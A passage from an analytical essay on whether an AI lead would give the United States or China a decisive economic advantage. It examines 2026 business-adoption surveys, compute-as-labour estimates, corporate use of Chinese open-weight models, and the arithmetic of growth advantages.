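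The main reply is that AI could remove the cause of this delay. People had to learn to use earlier technologies and reorganise their work around them. An AI system able to do most jobs would not require people to retrain, and it could plan the reorganisation itself. Aschenbrenner expected companies to take on such systems much as they take on remote workers.

If AI could replace workers, a country's workforce would depend partly on its chips. Suppose each H100-equivalent could run ten AI workers as productive as people. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would add 20 million workers to the more than 700 million it already has. With seven times as much compute, the United States would add 140 million and almost double its workforce. The figure of ten is hypothetical, and running AI workers on every chip would leave none for research. But the example shows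 how replacing labour could make the lead in compute matter far more than skilled workers or good management.

Physical work would still limit the economic gain. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that robots succeeded at 89 percent of handling tasks in simulation but only 12 percent of real household tasks. If half of all work were physical and AI could do only the other half, output could at most double, and only after the workers AI replaced had moved into physical jobs.

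A country that gets advanced AI first may also suffer more from its mistakes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows Ding's image of a sprint to develop advanced AI followed by a marathon to adopt it, and adds that accidents and disruption will reduce the benefit. For example, a leader might gain 10 units a year from AI and lose 4 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts a year later, gains 9 a year and loses 1. The rival's total would equal the leader's four years after the leader started.

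### What businesses and workers reported in 2026

In 2026 surveys, the share of businesses using AI ranged from a quarter to almost nine tenths, mainly because the surveys defined use differently. The lowest figure is from the US Census Bureau, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The highest is from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, while the polling company Gallup asks American employees about their own work.

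| Survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, US workplaces, reported December 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup, US employees, August 2026 | The employee uses AI at work every day | 16% |
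| Gallup, US employees, August 2026 | The employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |

Changes in survey wording can look like changes in the economy. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the Census figure for AI use jumped from about 10 to 18 percent in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about any business function instead of only "producing goods or services". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence" in the survey. AI use did grow between the two changes. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, it rose from about 30 percent in February to 41 percent in October. Daily use among employees grew by more than half in a year, from 10 percent in August 2025, according to Kemp in *AI Use at Work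 Rises*.

In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, 80 percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. That share was the same in 2025, although more organisations were by then using AI on a large scale. About 6 percent called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of profit or more. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten of the executives they questioned reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

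One explanation is that a small group of workers gets most of the benefit. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Nine percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and another 24 percent said between one and eight. Averaged over all workers, that is at least about an hour a week, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. But people may overestimate how much time they save, and saved time raises output only if they use it to do more work.

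The national statistics are even harder to read. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported in November that output per worker was rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while those industries cut staff. But if an industry that produces 5 percent of national output becomes 10 percent more productive, national productivity rises by only half a percent. Building data centres also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because it adds to output now even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive. Lichtenberg puts annual American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP.

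Comparable Chinese figures are scarce. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. That total includes people who use a chatbot only at home, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese businesses use AI. Without better data, nobody can tell whether Ding is right that China will adopt AI more slowly.

### American money and Chinese factories

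Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's summary of Stanford's AI Index. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out government funds. Adding a hypothetical $50 billion for those funds would lower the ratio to less than 5 to 1.

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in a year, while the United States installed 34,200. China's manufacturing output is less than twice America's, which explains only a small part of the difference. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, so the count is weak evidence that China is adopting AI faster. But Chinese factories already have the machines, suppliers and technicians, so if AI became good at controlling robots, China might gain more from a slightly worse model than the United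 States would from the best one.

The economic value of a lead in AI models depends on which kinds of work AI turns out to be useful for. Gains in software and office work would favour the United States, which has more compute and a larger service sector, while gains in manufacturing would favour China.

### American companies that use Chinese models

The best model does not always win the market. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

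IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies in the report use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the original. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees called the cases illustrative. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is.

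A company might choose a worse model if it costs less overall, even after staff handle the questions it can't answer. Suppose the best model answers 95 percent of customers' questions at 10 cents each, while a cheaper one answers 92 percent at 2 cents, and staff handle the rest. If each question passed to staff costs $1, the average cost per question is 15 cents with the best model and 10 cents with the cheaper one. If it costs $5, the averages are 35 and 42 cents. The two models cost the same when a question passed to staff costs about $2.67. A lead in models therefore wins the companies for which a model's failures are expensive, but much of the ordinary business can go to whoever is cheapest.

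Winning users this way does not necessarily make China richer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models gives those developers no profits to spend on chips. That use may still take revenue from American developers. The productivity gain goes to American companies, and if Ding is right, that gain matters more than where the model came from. The committees add that Chinese state funds and subsidised computing are covering developers' heavy losses, so those developers can keep expanding without profits for as long as the government is willing to pay.

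The committees are more worried about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

A developer cannot switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. If the company lost access to new versions, it could keep using the old one while it looked for a replacement. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months but said it could drop most of the others almost at once. This suggests China has little power to coerce American companies by withholding models.

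A model might also have hidden security flaws that ordinary tests miss. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that companies will ignore such risks to save money. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight alternatives.

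### How large a growth advantage would have to be

Suppose two economies are the same size and the rival's grows 2 percent a year. If the leader's grows 3 percent, an advantage of 1 percentage point, it will be twice as large as the rival's after

t = ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 71 years

With a 10-point advantage, it will take about 7.4 years. The table shows the size of the leader's economy as a multiple of the rival's.

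| Growth advantage | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 71 |
| 3 points | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 24 |
| 10 points | 1.21 | 1.60 | 2.55 | 7.4 |
| 30 points | 1.67 | 3.63 | 13.2 | 2.7 |

Past technologies belong near the top of the table. American productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then about 3 percent a year for a decade as companies learned to use computers. If the United States alone had gained those extra 1.5 percentage points and kept them, its economy would have taken almost 50 years to double relative to the others. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years. At that rate, the same doubling would take about 150 years.

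Those executives could be badly wrong, especially if AI learns to do most jobs. Companies have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effects before. Business use of AI in the Census survey is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, but in McKinsey's survey, only about half as many respondents reported AI-related job cuts as had expected them the year before.

The table also assumes that the rival never gets the same growth. If Chinese companies got the same boost seven months later, a 10-point advantage in annual growth would leave the American economy only about 6 percent larger. To double in those seven months, the American economy would have to grow at a rate that would more than triple its size in a year. But businesses can take much longer to adopt a technology than developers take to copy it. If Chinese businesses were five years slower to put AI to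 use, the same 10-point advantage would leave the American economy about 60 percent larger. The lag in adoption could therefore matter much more than the lag between the models.

Even a 10-point growth advantage shifts the balance slowly compared with a military breakthrough, raising the leader's share of the two economies' combined output from 50 to 52.3 percent in a year. If the leader's chance of winning a war also rose by 2.3 points, that would be a smaller shift than the four points a year at which the states in the example of Powell's model could still reach a deal. Under Fearon's assumptions, it could be enough to lead to an attack.

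An economic window would therefore need an advantage of tens of percentage points, or one of about ten points that the rival could not copy for years. The adoption and profit figures for 2026 fall far short of both. The two governments might also disagree about who was ahead. In 2025, the American economy was about 1.6 times as large as China's at market exchange rates, but China's was about a third larger after adjusting for differences in prices.

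### Readings that would show economic conversion

| Reading | Would show conversion | Would only seem to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business use | Most companies in several industries hand whole jobs to AI | More companies answer yes to a broader question | Weeks to months |
| Company profits | The share reporting an effect rises well above 37 percent | Companies that sell AI profit while their customers do not | Up to a year |
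| Reinvestment | Revenue from AI pays for the next data centres | Investors or older businesses pay for them | Months |
| Manufacturing | Factories produce much more with the same workers and machines | Companies install more robots | A year or more |
| National productivity | One country's output per hour grows several points faster for years | A construction boom raises output | One year for a huge effect, about a decade for a small one |
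| Dependence | Companies give in to a foreign government's demands to keep a model | Many companies download it | Usually unknown until a dispute |

A lasting rise in national productivity growth can take years to detect because growth ordinarily varies from year to year. Suppose it typically varies by 1.5 percentage points. The error in an average over n years is then 1.5/√n points, so it would take nine years of data before a lasting rise of 1 point was twice as large as the error. A rise of 10 points would stand out in the first year's figures.

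A gain too small to detect for nine years is also too small to open a window quickly, which is partly reassuring. But a large gain could still come with little warning. Productivity figures can stay flat while companies reorganise, so the weak results of 2026 are compatible with both slow adoption and AI suddenly replacing a great deal of labour in 2029. After two years of a 10-point advantage, the leader's economy would be a fifth larger than its rival's. A rival that had waited for those figures would still need years to build its own chip factories and data centres.

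An earlier signal would be how long most companies take to hand a job over to AI once a model can do it. Under Ding's pattern, this delay should stay at several years or more. If it fell to a few months in one occupation after another, AI would be breaking the pattern, and the change would be visible in employers' records well before it appeared in the national accounts. The evidence so far is closer to Ding's pattern. McKinsey found that the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, but the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent.
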